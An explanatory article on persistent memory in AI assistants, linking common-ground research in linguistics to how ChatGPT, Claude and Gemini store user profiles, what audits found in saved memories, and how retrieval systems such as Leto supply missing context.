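# Persistent assistant memory as a substitute for shared context with users

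## What a short request leaves out

Persistent memory is information about a user that an AI assistant keeps after a session ends and uses in later ones. With it, a user can type "book my usual restaurant for tomorrow" and expect a table. The request, which comes from a benchmark for assistants with memory, leaves out the restaurant, the time and the size of the party. A colleague who has had dinner with the user every other Friday for a year could probably supply the restaurant and time and would know to ask about the size of the party, but an assistant with no history with the user has only the request.

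Such a request is underspecified, meaning it omits details the assistant needs to carry it out correctly for this particular user. The omission is rarely careless, since people talk to each other this way all the time, and it works because they have a history together. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how it works since the 1960s, and their account explains why users write so little and what an assistant with no memory of the user lacks.

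### Common ground

Common ground is what two parties both know and know that they share, so neither needs to state it. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, builds the idea from presupposition. To presuppose something is to take it for granted and to assume that the others in the conversation do too. In his simplest model, common ground is common belief, meaning that everyone in the group believes a proposition, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. A speaker presupposes whatever they believe to be common belief. That belief can be false, in which case the speaker leaves out information the hearer doesn't have.

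In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may not have known she has a sister, but he can accept that she does and carry on the conversation. Philosophers call this accommodation. An assistant with no memory of the user can likewise accept that the user has a "usual restaurant". But unlike Bob, who doesn't need to know who the sister is, the assistant has to know which restaurant to book.

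The words "and so on without end" raise a problem, which Clark and Marshall illustrate in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981). Ann asks Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. They read the early edition of the newspaper together, and it listed *A Day at the Races*; the late edition corrected this to *Monkey Business*. If only Ann has seen the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film. If Bob has seen it too but doesn't know that Ann has, he may still think of the wrong film, because he assumes she is going by the early edition. Clark and Marshall keep adding layers of this kind and show that no finite number is enough to rule out a misunderstanding. They call knowledge with all the layers mutual knowledge. Checking the layers one by one would take forever, yet people refer to films in a second or two.

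Their answer is that people look for a single piece of evidence that yields every layer at once. Two people sit at a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. Neither has to check anything more. In general, a state of affairs G gives two people mutual knowledge of a fact p on three conditions:

- both have reason to believe that G holds;
- G indicates to both that each has reason to believe this;
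- G indicates to both that p.

A speaker and hearer have the strongest evidence that they share knowledge of something when they are both present with it. An earlier mention in conversation is weaker evidence, because the speaker must also assume that the hearer understood it and can recall it. Membership in the same community is also evidence. For example, two psychiatrists can both take Freud's theory of neurosis as known once each knows the other's profession.

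Clark and Marshall compare the knowledge a hearer needs to an encyclopedia of what each community knows and a diary of what the hearer has experienced and with whom. Clark (2025) similarly distinguishes communal common ground, which rests on general knowledge, from personal common ground, which rests on joint experience. Understanding "my usual restaurant" requires the diary. A language model may know the name of every restaurant in town but have no record of this user eating at any of them. Clark writes that chatbots can establish only limited personal common ground with people because they have no biography. Persistent memory gives an assistant something like the missing diary, but a stored profile falls short of mutual knowledge because the user may not know what is in it.

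### Grounding and its price

People have to work to build common ground as they talk. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call this work grounding, in which speakers check that the hearer has understood something and that both may now treat it as shared. In a recorded exchange that Clark and Brennan analyze, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?" and he says "yeah" before she answers no. Alan's question had a presentation phase, in which he offered the words, and an acceptance phase, in which Barbara gave evidence that she had understood them. In the acceptance phase, people seek only enough understanding for the purpose at hand.

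Each extra turn takes effort, and Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimize the total effort both sides spend between the first words and their acceptance. This principle of least collaborative effort explains why a speaker will often offer a short and possibly inadequate phrase: it saves both sides time if it works, and the hearer will say so if it doesn't. Davies (2006) tested the principle against its rivals on coded dialogues and found more support for one on which speakers minimize their own effort. If Davies is right, a user who types six words is saving on typing and may not have considered what the assistant will have to do to work out what was left out.

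### How shared history shortens descriptions

The best-known measurements of this brevity come from matching tasks. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer found in 1964 that people who refer repeatedly to the same odd figure use shorter and shorter phrases for it, but only if the listener can talk back. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, who report that result in *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986), ran a version of the task with eight pairs of Stanford students. A screen separated the partners, who each had the same 12 abstract figures. One partner, the director, had to get the other to arrange the figures in a particular order. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

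One director began by describing a figure as a person who is ice skating, with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth round it was "the ice skater". Over all the pairs, the change was large:

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Placements settled by one description and one "okay" | 18% | 84% |
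| Placements where the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |

Most of the reduction in words came between the first and second rounds. The pairs made mistakes in only 2% of placements, so they used fewer words without becoming inaccurate.

Part of the drop may have a simpler cause than common ground. Descriptions also got shorter within a round, as fewer figures remained to choose from, but that effect faded. The director used 4.6 fewer words with each position in the first round and only 0.4 fewer in the sixth, by which time the pairs had settled on names that worked whatever other figures were on the table. *Unconfounding Common Ground*, a paper in *Discourse Processes*, argues more generally that to show an effect of common ground, an experiment must hold the information constant and vary only whether the partners share it. The matching task does not do that, so some of the saving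 may reflect what the director had learned about describing the figures. The 1964 result is evidence that practice was not the only cause, since a director who merely got better at describing should have needed no replies.

Despite this objection, an assistant that has the restaurant's name in memory can make the booking, whether or not it and the user "share" the name in Clark and Marshall's demanding sense. This is why memory is a plausible substitute for shared context.

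People also misjudge how much they share. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarizes work by Krauss and Susan Fussell in which speakers overestimated what their partners knew, started with minimal descriptions and relied on feedback to repair them. Outside the laboratory, such repairs can be frequent. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 text chats in which one person helped another with the Ubuntu operating system, and found that 61% had at least one disruption because the two had different ideas of what they shared. For instance, a helper would assume that the other person knew how to use a basic command. These disruptions occurred in 53% of the chats that solved the problem and 64% of those that made no progress. That gap is modest,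 and it doesn't show that the disruptions caused the failures, since a hard problem could produce both.

### The same habit with assistants

Some users bring the habit to software that has no shared history with them. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2026) looked for it in WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats between anonymous users and a free assistant that ran on OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. The assistant had no memory because each chat was a separate session and users could not create accounts. The researchers screened 11,429 chats about the programming language Python and found 450 in which the user seemed to assume an ability the assistant lacked, most often internet access.

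In eight of these, the assistant could not remember an earlier session. One user opened with "i have code that you and i were working on earlier", pasted a script, and grew impatient when the assistant described the code as if it were new. Another asked the assistant to repeat "the previous programming problem" with the answers rounded to dollars and cents. The replies were inconsistent. In one chat, the assistant explained that it retained nothing between sessions. In another, a user said their laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics, and the assistant asked whether they would like to continue it.

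Eight chats are too few to show more than that the habit exists. The count is probably low, because the researchers left out users who mentioned an earlier session but pasted in what the assistant would need, and because their screening may have missed cases. It also covers only open references to the past, so it misses users who write "fix the error" and paste in nothing, even though they have left out just as much.

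A good human partner would catch such gaps by asking. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) measured how often large language models ask, by labeling turns in WildChat and in logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. Users also made about 16 times as many follow-up requests, which build on the previous turn to seek something more, as the models did.

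The first of these figures can mislead because it compares models with the users they were talking to, whose role is different. The people who played assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. But instead of asking, the models often gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, as if to cover several readings of the request at once. They did this in 45% of their turns, against 5% for the human assistants. An early misunderstanding also tended to lead to another. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn was a correction or a rephrasing rose from 12% at the start to 30% once the user had already made one.

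Shaikh and colleagues then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. Some are complete as they stand, while others, such as "I need to remove a heart" or a block of code with no instruction, call for a question. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta averaged 23%, where random choice would score 33%. They were right 96% of the time when no question was necessary and 2% of the time when one was. Newer models have since replaced all seven, and Poelitz and colleagues note that a current tool, Microsoft's Copilot Researcher, opens with clarifying questions. The failure lay largely in the models' default behavior, since even the old models could ask when told to. One of the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 54% after the researchers added an instruction to ask whenever a separate program predicted trouble.

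### Five ways to fill a gap

There are five ways to fill in the details missing from the restaurant request. The user can state them, but must then type them every time and foresee what the assistant doesn't know. The assistant can ask, which takes an extra turn and, as Shaikh and colleagues warn, may lead the user to disclose sensitive information unintentionally. It can look them up in a calendar, a mailbox or a card statement, which saves the user from answering a question but takes time and computation and opens accounts that contain much unrelated information. It can remember them from earlier sessions, which is quick when the request comes, but someone has to store, protect and correct the record in the meantime. Or it can guess, which takes no extra effort at first but may send the user to the wrong restaurant.

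Exploration is whatever an assistant does to find missing background before it acts, including asking questions and looking things up. Persistent memory replaces some of that work with work done earlier, and how much it can replace depends on the missing detail. Past bookings may well show which restaurant the user wants, and perhaps what time. But if the user has invited two friends for tomorrow and told nobody else, the size of the party isn't in any record of past dinners, and an assistant would be guessing if it filled in the number from memory.

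The drawbacks also last for different lengths of time. A question is over once the user answers it, but the restaurant's name stays on file, along with everything else the assistant has kept, while the same user asks for help with a tax return or a letter to a doctor.

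## How assistants turn conversations into a stored profile

If the restaurant's name is on file when the user asks for a table, the assistant must have saved it in an earlier session. The company that runs the assistant decides what the assistant may read, what triggers a save, what form the record takes and how outdated entries are corrected. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made these decisions differently and have since revised them. Of their assistants, ChatGPT is the best one to examine in detail because it has gone through three designs and outside researchers have analyzed thousands of the entries it wrote.

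### Notes written during a chat

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024 and launched it that April. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2024) described two ways ChatGPT could save a fact. The user could ask ChatGPT to remember it, or ChatGPT could pick it up unprompted. If a user had mentioned a toddler who loved jellyfish, ChatGPT might later suggest a jellyfish in a party hat for the child's birthday card. ChatGPT keeps these facts as separate short notes called saved memories.

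ChatGPT saves memories by calling a tool, much as it does to generate an image or search a file. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced the steps in data that users had exported from their accounts. When the model identifies something in a user's message as useful for later, it passes a sentence about the user to a tool called bio, which stores the sentence and returns a standard confirmation. In one of the paper's examples, a user wrote "I prefer work life balance", and ChatGPT saved the preference without being asked.

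The model determines what counts as useful, within limits that OpenAI sets. According to a leaked copy of its instructions that Dash and colleagues cite, ChatGPT should keep preferences, recurring tasks and anything the user asks it to keep. It should otherwise leave out trivial or short-lived facts and sensitive matters such as health.

A saved memory doesn't change unless the subject comes up again. Someone who told ChatGPT in June about a trip to Singapore in July could still have an entry in September describing the trip as upcoming. In *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of the current design, OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories tended to go stale and compares using them to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

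### Profiles written in the background

In April 2025 OpenAI added a second kind of memory. A background process, which the company calls dreaming, goes through a user's past conversations and writes a profile from them. This synthesized memory can include things that a note written mid-chat would miss. For example, the process could infer a "usual restaurant" from three separate chats about where to eat on a Friday, even if no single message seemed worth saving. The process runs repeatedly, so it can replace what it wrote before.

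The first version worked alongside saved memories because, according to OpenAI, it was never good enough to work alone. Paying subscribers got it first. In June 2025, free users got a lighter version that provided only short-term continuity.

The June 2026 version, Dreaming V3, works alone. Users now see a prose profile sorted under headings such as work, hobbies and travel instead of a list of facts, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to run the process for free users to about a fifth of what it was, which made it practical to offer it to them too.

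The main change is in how ChatGPT revises its stored memories. After a trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In OpenAI's example, a user who is back home wants take-out from somewhere still open. With the outdated memory, ChatGPT answers that it is 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and lists 24-hour places there. With the revised memory, it starts with restaurants near the user's home in Portola Valley, California.

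The range of inputs has also grown. As of October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* listed past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions the user writes), files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Which of these apply depends on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT could therefore pick up a restaurant's name from a booking confirmation, even if the user has never typed it into a chat.

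ChatGPT searches this material for relevant background only when that seems likely to improve the answer. It may also use what it finds to word a web search, for instance by adding the user's city or diet to a search for restaurants. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can draw from past chats.

The new design stays current, unlike the old list of saved memories, but it is harder to inspect. Users could read the old list item by item. They now see a high-level summary, which OpenAI warns may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. They can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, switch back to saved memories where that option exists, or check the sources listed under some replies, though that list may also be incomplete.

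### OpenAI's three tests

OpenAI tested the version of each of the three designs available to paying subscribers against three goals for memory. The Decoder and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reported the scores, but neither gave a 2024 figure for the third test.

| Test | What ChatGPT has to do | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
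|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Answer a prompt that depends on a fact about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Preferences | Respect a preference or constraint from an earlier chat | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Currency over time | Answer correctly when the passage of time changes the right answer | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

In the recall test, ChatGPT has to use the fact correctly in its answer. In OpenAI's example, a photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general guide and leaves the user to check which parts fit together. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and flashes and recommends a particular trigger. A typical case for preferences is a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas without mentioning the diet. The take-out request is the sort of problem the third test covers.

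Between 2025 and 2026, scores improved most on staying current over time, rising 23 points. This was the weakness that OpenAI most wanted background revision to fix. Dreaming V3 still failed a quarter of the prompts testing this ability and more than a quarter of those about preferences. If OpenAI tested each design with that year's model, some of the improvement since 2024 may come from better underlying models.

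All three tests reward ChatGPT for using memory where a prompt calls for it. As OpenAI describes them, none measures how often ChatGPT brings up a remembered fact where it doesn't belong, so a system could score well on all three and still do this often.

One of OpenAI's examples also shows a limit on what better scores can achieve. A user asks for help with a few free days after a work trip to Singapore, and ChatGPT plans them around what it has stored: an interest in wildlife photography, a need for strong air conditioning and a dislike of cramped seating for one. It then asks what the exact dates are and whether the user's work has already decided the hotel, because nothing the user had told it answered either question.

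### Claude's topic files

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, originally kept a summary of the user's chats that it refreshed every 24 hours, and a small number of organizations still use that version. In August 2026, Anthropic switched to saving memories during the conversation, as it announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next chat starts from the new date. The user can say "remember this", but Claude also saves things without being told.

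Claude stores what it learns from conversations in short files, each on one topic, and users can open, edit or delete any of them. If a user replaces a company's old name in one file, Claude uses the new name in every later conversation. The files are easier to check than a summary that may leave things out, but someone has to read them to find the mistakes.

Saving memories immediately also has a drawback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*. It removes the pause after a conversation in which a user might have decided not to keep the exchange. That pause probably made little difference to most people, because Claude did not ask for approval before summarizing a chat. A user would have had to know about the process and step in before it ran.

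The August change also merged the chat assistant's memory with that of Claude Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks, such as building a budget for an event. Both now read and write the same record. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user plans a conference agenda in chat, and Cowork later prepares the logistics document with the number of guests, the city and the speakers already filled in. The merger covers only Cowork tasks that run in Anthropic's cloud, while those that run on the user's own computer don't use memory. The update also excludes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

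Anthropic has widened what Claude keeps about users. As of November 2026, its help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists, for the older system, the user's role, projects and working style, all related to work. For the new system, it adds the people and places in the user's work and life. By default, Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects.

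Each project, a workspace for related chats, has its own memory. Claude uses it together with the user's general memory and can draw on it outside the project, unless the user separates the two. Claude can also search old chats on request, which Anthropic treats as a separate feature. If a user deletes a chat, the search can no longer find it, but the memory entries Claude wrote from it remain. ChatGPT's saved memories also remain after the user deletes the chat they came from.

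Memory is on by default for individual Claude users, both free and paying. In August, employees of business customers had to turn it on themselves after their employer had allowed it. Anthropic has since turned memory on by default for most organizations created on or after October 31, 2026, and their employees can turn it off.

### Gemini's chats and connected apps

Gemini, Google's assistant, draws its memory from several sources with different default settings. The simplest is information that users save on purpose, either on a settings page or by telling Gemini in a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car".

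In August 2025 Google began letting Gemini learn from past chats without users asking it to, under a setting called personal context. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced that the setting would be on by default. It began with one model in selected countries, and 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that Google was extending it to free users everywhere except Europe. It has since reached the UK, where it is called Memory and is also on by default.

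Connected accounts are different because the user has to turn them on. With Personal Intelligence, which Google launched for paying US subscribers in January 2026, Gemini can read Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history and saved activity from Search and Maps. Google says this gives Gemini insights about the user, their relationships and the people around them. To include photos, users must first let Google group them by face and then identify their own face. Google later opened the feature to most of the world, but not to the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria, according to its product page.

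For the dinner booking, a connected mailbox may be more useful than any memory of chats, since a confirmation email names the restaurant. Reading that email is exploration, because Gemini looks it up when needed. But once Gemini has used the email in a chat, the restaurant is in the chat history too. So if users want Gemini to forget information from a connected app, Google tells them to disconnect the app and delete the chats that mention that information.

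The profile Gemini builds of each user became easier to see in late 2026. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes a summary, so far only for paying US users, that sorts the main facts into categories such as career and interests. Users can rewrite or delete any line, and Gemini keeps a history of the changes. The profile depends on a separate setting, on by default for adults, that saves chats to the user's Google account.

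In TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*, the reporter found the summary remarkably accurate overall, but it confused some of the reporter's real interests with experiments they had run using Gemini. One person's profile can't show how common this mistake is. It happens because a chat shows what someone asked about but may not show why.

### What ChatGPT wrote about its users

Company documentation describes what memory is designed to keep. Two teams studied what ChatGPT actually keeps by asking users to donate their exported data for research and searching it for entries written with the bio tool.

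Dash and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a site for paid research volunteers. Each participant had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. They obtained their files under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, focused on health information. They used data that users in four countries donated in February 2026 through Clickworker, a similar site.

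| | Users mostly in the US and Europe | Users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| People whose donated data the researchers analyzed | 80 | 1,057 |
| People with memory entries | 65 | 766 |
| Memory entries | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| Entries with no detected request from the user | 96% | 95% |
| Model that labeled the contents | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |

Both teams found that users rarely ask the assistant to save an entry. Dash and colleagues counted user messages containing phrases such as "remember", "save" or "add to memory" as requests, and found only 84. A word list can miss requests, especially from people who write in other languages or make typing errors. But Zaman and Hoque used a list in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu that allowed for misspellings, and still found that fewer than 5% of entries followed a request. Missed wording is therefore unlikely to explain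 much of the result.

The exported data best fits OpenAI's original 2024 description of saved memories, in which ChatGPT could pick up details by itself as well as when asked. It fits less well with OpenAI's 2026 statement that saved memories had relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember, or with The Decoder's account that ChatGPT had saved only what users explicitly told it to.

A user who mentions being vegetarian may well hope that ChatGPT will remember it, even without asking it to. But users may also not notice when ChatGPT saves something they didn't ask it to save. OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice in September 2024, yet the notice did not appear every time when Zaman and Hoque tried the feature.

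Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the entries by content. It marked 28% as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, most often names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity. It placed 7% in the GDPR's special categories, which include health, religion and political opinions. More than half of the participants (54%) had at least one entry in a special category, and 35% had one about health.

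The 28% is best read as the share of entries whose wording reveals something identifying. The GDPR defines personal data as any information that relates to an identifiable person, so a note attached to someone's account would normally count, whatever it is about. The figure is approximate. When two of the researchers labeled 100 English entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time.

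The smaller figure may matter more because OpenAI had promised in 2024 to steer ChatGPT away from saving sensitive information, such as health details, unless users asked. Seven percent of the entries is about 140. Even if all 84 requested entries were among them, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 without a detected request. Labeling errors could change that number considerably but probably wouldn't reduce it to zero.

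GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the entries. The researchers took their categories from work on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. One entry was about a user's fear of failure in career decisions, and another was about a user who found that marijuana helped them slow down. These intimate examples aren't typical. Desires were by far the largest category, at 73% of the psychological entries, and they include the ordinary preferences that memory is supposed to keep. Only 14% of the psychological entries recorded an emotion.

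### How faithful the entries are

A stored profile can replace a question to the user only if it is accurate. Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users said, but this figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history, including earlier memory entries. A long history contains most common words, so some of that overlap is weak evidence of grounding. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that prompted it, the overlap fell to 47%.

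GPT-4o also judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and the remaining 9% as having weak support or none. Two researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with nearly all. The true error rate may be lower than 9%, because some entries that looked unsupported came from uploaded files that GPT-4o had not seen.

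The mistakes resemble the one in the TechRadar reporter's profile. Each time, ChatGPT turned a single request into a statement about the person. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That's a fair guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else's party. Another asked for cheap meals that would give more energy through the day, and ChatGPT saved that the user wants to improve their energy levels by changing their diet.

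The researchers then estimated what the record would contain if ChatGPT wrote an entry for every message, instead of about one in 11 as it had in the conversations they studied. They trained smaller models to imitate its entries, using examples from five users, and ran them on all the messages, including those ChatGPT had passed over. The imitation was rough. With the best of these models, the share of entries with sensitive information rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%, and the share with psychological information rose from 52% to between 55% and 59%. The proportions changed little, but they applied to many more entries. A process that reads whole conversations in the background can draw on all this material, although the experiment can't show how much of it Dreaming keeps.

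### When a passing symptom becomes a trait

Zaman and Hoque used Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model they could run without sending the data to an outside company, to check 179,057 conversations and all the memory entries for personal health information. It found such information in 21% of the conversations and 41% of the entries, which suggests that ChatGPT selectively saved health information.

The same model's scores for the entries undermine that reading. Of the 2,899 entries in the 41%, the model put 62% in a category for age, gender or occupation and another 17% in one for habits such as diet and exercise. It also rated every entry's privacy risk from 1 to 5, where 1 means the text is general or contains no personal health information. It gave 82% of all entries a 1, so at least 1,600 of the 2,899 have a health label and a score that contradicts it. By these scores, 18% of entries held personal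 health information, slightly less than the share of conversations that did. High-risk material made up 3.6% of both entries and conversations.

The more important finding is that the wording changes between a chat and an entry. Suppose someone asks about a cough and a slight fever they have had for a few days. ChatGPT writes that the "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". The entry is in the present tense and has no date, so months later it reads as a description of a chronic illness. Other entries recorded treatment for opioid addiction or a cut-off electricity supply as lasting facts about the user. Some combined an occupation, an age and a diagnosis in a single note, which makes the person easier to identify than if those details were scattered over many chats.

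Zaman and Hoque support this with selected examples, in which they replaced identifying details with invented ones. They did not trace each symptom from chat to memory and count how many lost their dates, so how often this happens is unknown. Symptoms were the main subject in 16% of the conversations with health information but in only 4% of the corresponding memory entries. This could even be evidence against the claim, since ChatGPT may have left out most passing complaints, as its instructions on short-lived facts require. Or it may have rewritten them as lasting conditions, which the model then filed under another label.

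Dreaming V3 might correct some of these entries, since it revises memory as time passes. It can put a July trip in the past tense once July is over, but a cough has no scheduled end, and people rarely return to a chat to report that they have recovered.

Neither audit shows whether it does, because all the data in the health audit and probably all the data in the earlier one predate June 2026. Both audits also cover only saved memories. From April 2025, ChatGPT kept its first synthesized profile alongside those memories, so many of these users' records held more than the researchers could see. The participants were paid volunteers who knew how to export their data, and users with less technical skill may share different things.

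Repeating the audit on the current system will be harder because, as far as Zaman and Hoque know, ChatGPT's data export no longer contains memory entries. They also found no memory field when they exported their own data from Claude and Gemini. Anthropic now states that Claude's exports include all memory data, so researchers could try a similar audit on Claude.

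## How an assistant chooses between remembering, asking and guessing

A stored fact can affect a reply only if it is in the context window, the text a language model reads when it answers. An assistant may have stored the name of the user's usual restaurant, but if the name isn't in the context window with the request, the assistant has to ask or guess as if it had no memory. Even with the name, the assistant has to notice which other details of the request are missing.

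### How memories reach the model

The simplest method is to load a profile of the user at the start of every conversation. In *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, Khemani (2026) describes a year he spent working out from the outside how commercial assistants do this. He got ChatGPT to print its profile of him, which had 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude's was about 1,000 tokens long. These are one user's observations, and he made them before Claude switched to topic files.

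A profile uses computing power when the assistant rewrites it and again whenever the model reads it. Khemani calculates the total cost as the number of updates times the cost of each, plus the number of conversations times the profile's length times the price per token. Over 100 conversations, the model reads 400,000 extra tokens if the profile is 4,000 tokens long, even if the profile is never useful. This is a reason to keep profiles short, but a short profile leaves out most of what a user has told the assistant.

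The second method, retrieval, loads stored items only after the user makes a request. Software converts each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for the request, and loads the items whose numbers are closest to the request's. The programmer Simon Willison first guessed that ChatGPT's 2025 memory worked this way, but he changed his mind after another researcher's investigation indicated that ChatGPT kept a summary of past chats and inserted it into each new one.

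The third method is to let the model search old chats itself. Claude started out this way in August 2025, with no profile. Willison asked Claude to list its tools and found one that searches past chats and another that fetches recent chats, optionally by date. Anthropic says these searches appear in the conversation, so the user can see that Claude has looked something up. But the model first needs a reason to search. The word "usual" in a restaurant request strongly hints that past chats are relevant, but "find me a hotel in Chicago" gives no such hint.

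Khemani found that by mid-2026, ChatGPT and Claude had both come to use a profile in every conversation and a search tool for the rest.

### What matching on the request misses

Retrieval finds memories that resemble the request, but the memory that matters may not resemble it. *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to book a hotel. The assistant has stored one memory about hotels and another that the user uses a wheelchair. Retrieval returns only the memory about hotels, so the assistant books a place that fits the request as worded but the user can't use.

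Other researchers have built tests around the same problem. *Towards Root Memory* (2026) pairs a memory that sounds like the request with one that doesn't but is necessary for a good answer, and checks whether the system retrieves the first and misses the second. In an example from *EvoMemState* (2026), a user asks for vacation ideas. Retrieval finds an old note that the user likes hiking but may miss a later one that rules out strenuous activity.

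Assistants sometimes fail to use a memory even when they have retrieved it. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) tested each of 497 memories with a question that asked for it directly and a request that needed it, often without naming it. Six memory systems recalled the memory when asked but failed to use it for the request in 21% to 27% of cases. For models that had the full history in context, the figure was 11% to 16%. Of the memories that the six systems left unused, 36% never reached the model and 64% did, so perfect retrieval alone would have fixed at most about a third of these failures.

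Loading the whole history into context doesn't solve the problem either. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote tasks in which users state a preference or procedure once and leave it out of later requests. An agent that retrieved memories by similarity completed 16% of the tasks that involved operating apps, and one with a long history in its context completed 21%.

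### A profile written before the request

Chen and Paracha built their memory system, Leto, to supply context that a request leaves out. When a conversation ends, Leto extracts short factual claims from it and links each one to the messages it came from. Between conversations, it rewrites a brief profile of facts about the user that apply to any request, such as standing preferences and constraints. It also merges related facts and drops preferences that newer ones have replaced. The profile goes into every conversation, so if a user has mentioned using a wheelchair, that fact is already in context when they ask for a hotel. Leto then adds the facts that match the request, along with their original messages.

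Leto also scores memories by how useful they are likely to be. Chen and Paracha define the utility of a set of memories M for a request x as

U(x, M) = y(x, M) − y(x, ∅)

where y is 1 if the assistant succeeds at the task and 0 if it fails, and ∅ means no memory. Utility is 1 if the memories turn a failure into a success, −1 if they do the reverse, and 0 if they make no difference. An assistant can't run every request twice to find out, so Leto keeps a rough score for each memory instead:

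u = (k·u₀ + o₁ + … + oₙ) / (k + n)

u₀ is a forecast that Leto makes when it stores the memory, k is the weight of that forecast, and each o records the outcome of one of the n observed uses as 1 or 0. Suppose the forecast is 0.5 with a weight of 2, and the user confirms the assistant's answer twice and corrects it once. The score is then (1 + 2) / 5, or 0.6. Leto loads a retrieved memory only if its score reaches a threshold. The feedback is coarse because it applies to all the memories loaded for a reply.

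The advance profile made the most difference on PrefEval, a benchmark of 1,000 items. In each item, the user states a preference, ten unrelated exchanges follow, and the user then makes a request that the preference applies to.

| What the model had to work with | Answers that respected the preference |
|---|---|
| No memory | 1.4% |
| The whole history | 3.3% |
| Passages retrieved by similarity | 13.1% |
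| Hindsight, the best rival memory system | 44.2% |
| Leto | 60.5% |

Based on a rough check of overlapping words, the preference reached the model in 84% of items with Leto and in 12% to 69% with the other memory systems. When Leto supplied the preference, the model followed it 64% of the time. The whole-history run shows how often a model can fail to use a preference even when it is always in the context. But that run used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so it is a poor guide to current assistants.

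Leto's advantage disappears on some tests where it is clear from the request what to look for. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about details of long conversations, plain retrieval scored 74.6% and Leto 71.8%. On PERMA, a set of personalized tasks, retrieval also did slightly better when a task involved only one area of the user's life. When a task involved several areas, Leto completed 72.6% and retrieval 61.8%.

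The profile has drawbacks too. It takes up context in conversations that don't need it, and the model that writes it can misstate what the user told the assistant. Leto also keeps every conversation, because it can't predict which details will matter. Chen and Paracha's calculation counts the storage that unhelpful information uses but leaves out privacy.

### One request with and without memory

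OpenAI's example of the underwater photographer who wants automatic flash exposure shows what loaded memory adds to a reply and what it leaves unresolved. The answer depends on whether several pieces of equipment are compatible: the camera, its waterproof housing, a trigger that passes on the camera's exposure signal, a cable, and an underwater flash (strobe).

Without memory, ChatGPT lists six kinds of equipment, compares fiber-optic with electrical connections and gives sample combinations from several brands. It ends by saying that the exact parts depend on the user's camera, housing and strobe, but it doesn't ask which ones the user has.

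With memory, ChatGPT first names the user's equipment: a Sony A1 II camera in a Nauticam housing and two models of strobe, the Backscatter Mini Flash 3 and the Inon Z-330. It then checks manufacturers' and retailers' pages and finds that each strobe needs a different trigger and that probably no single trigger works for both. Its memory doesn't show which strobe the user has in mind. ChatGPT recommends the trigger for the Mini Flash 3 because the user takes close-up pictures, and also names the part to buy if the user means the Z-330.

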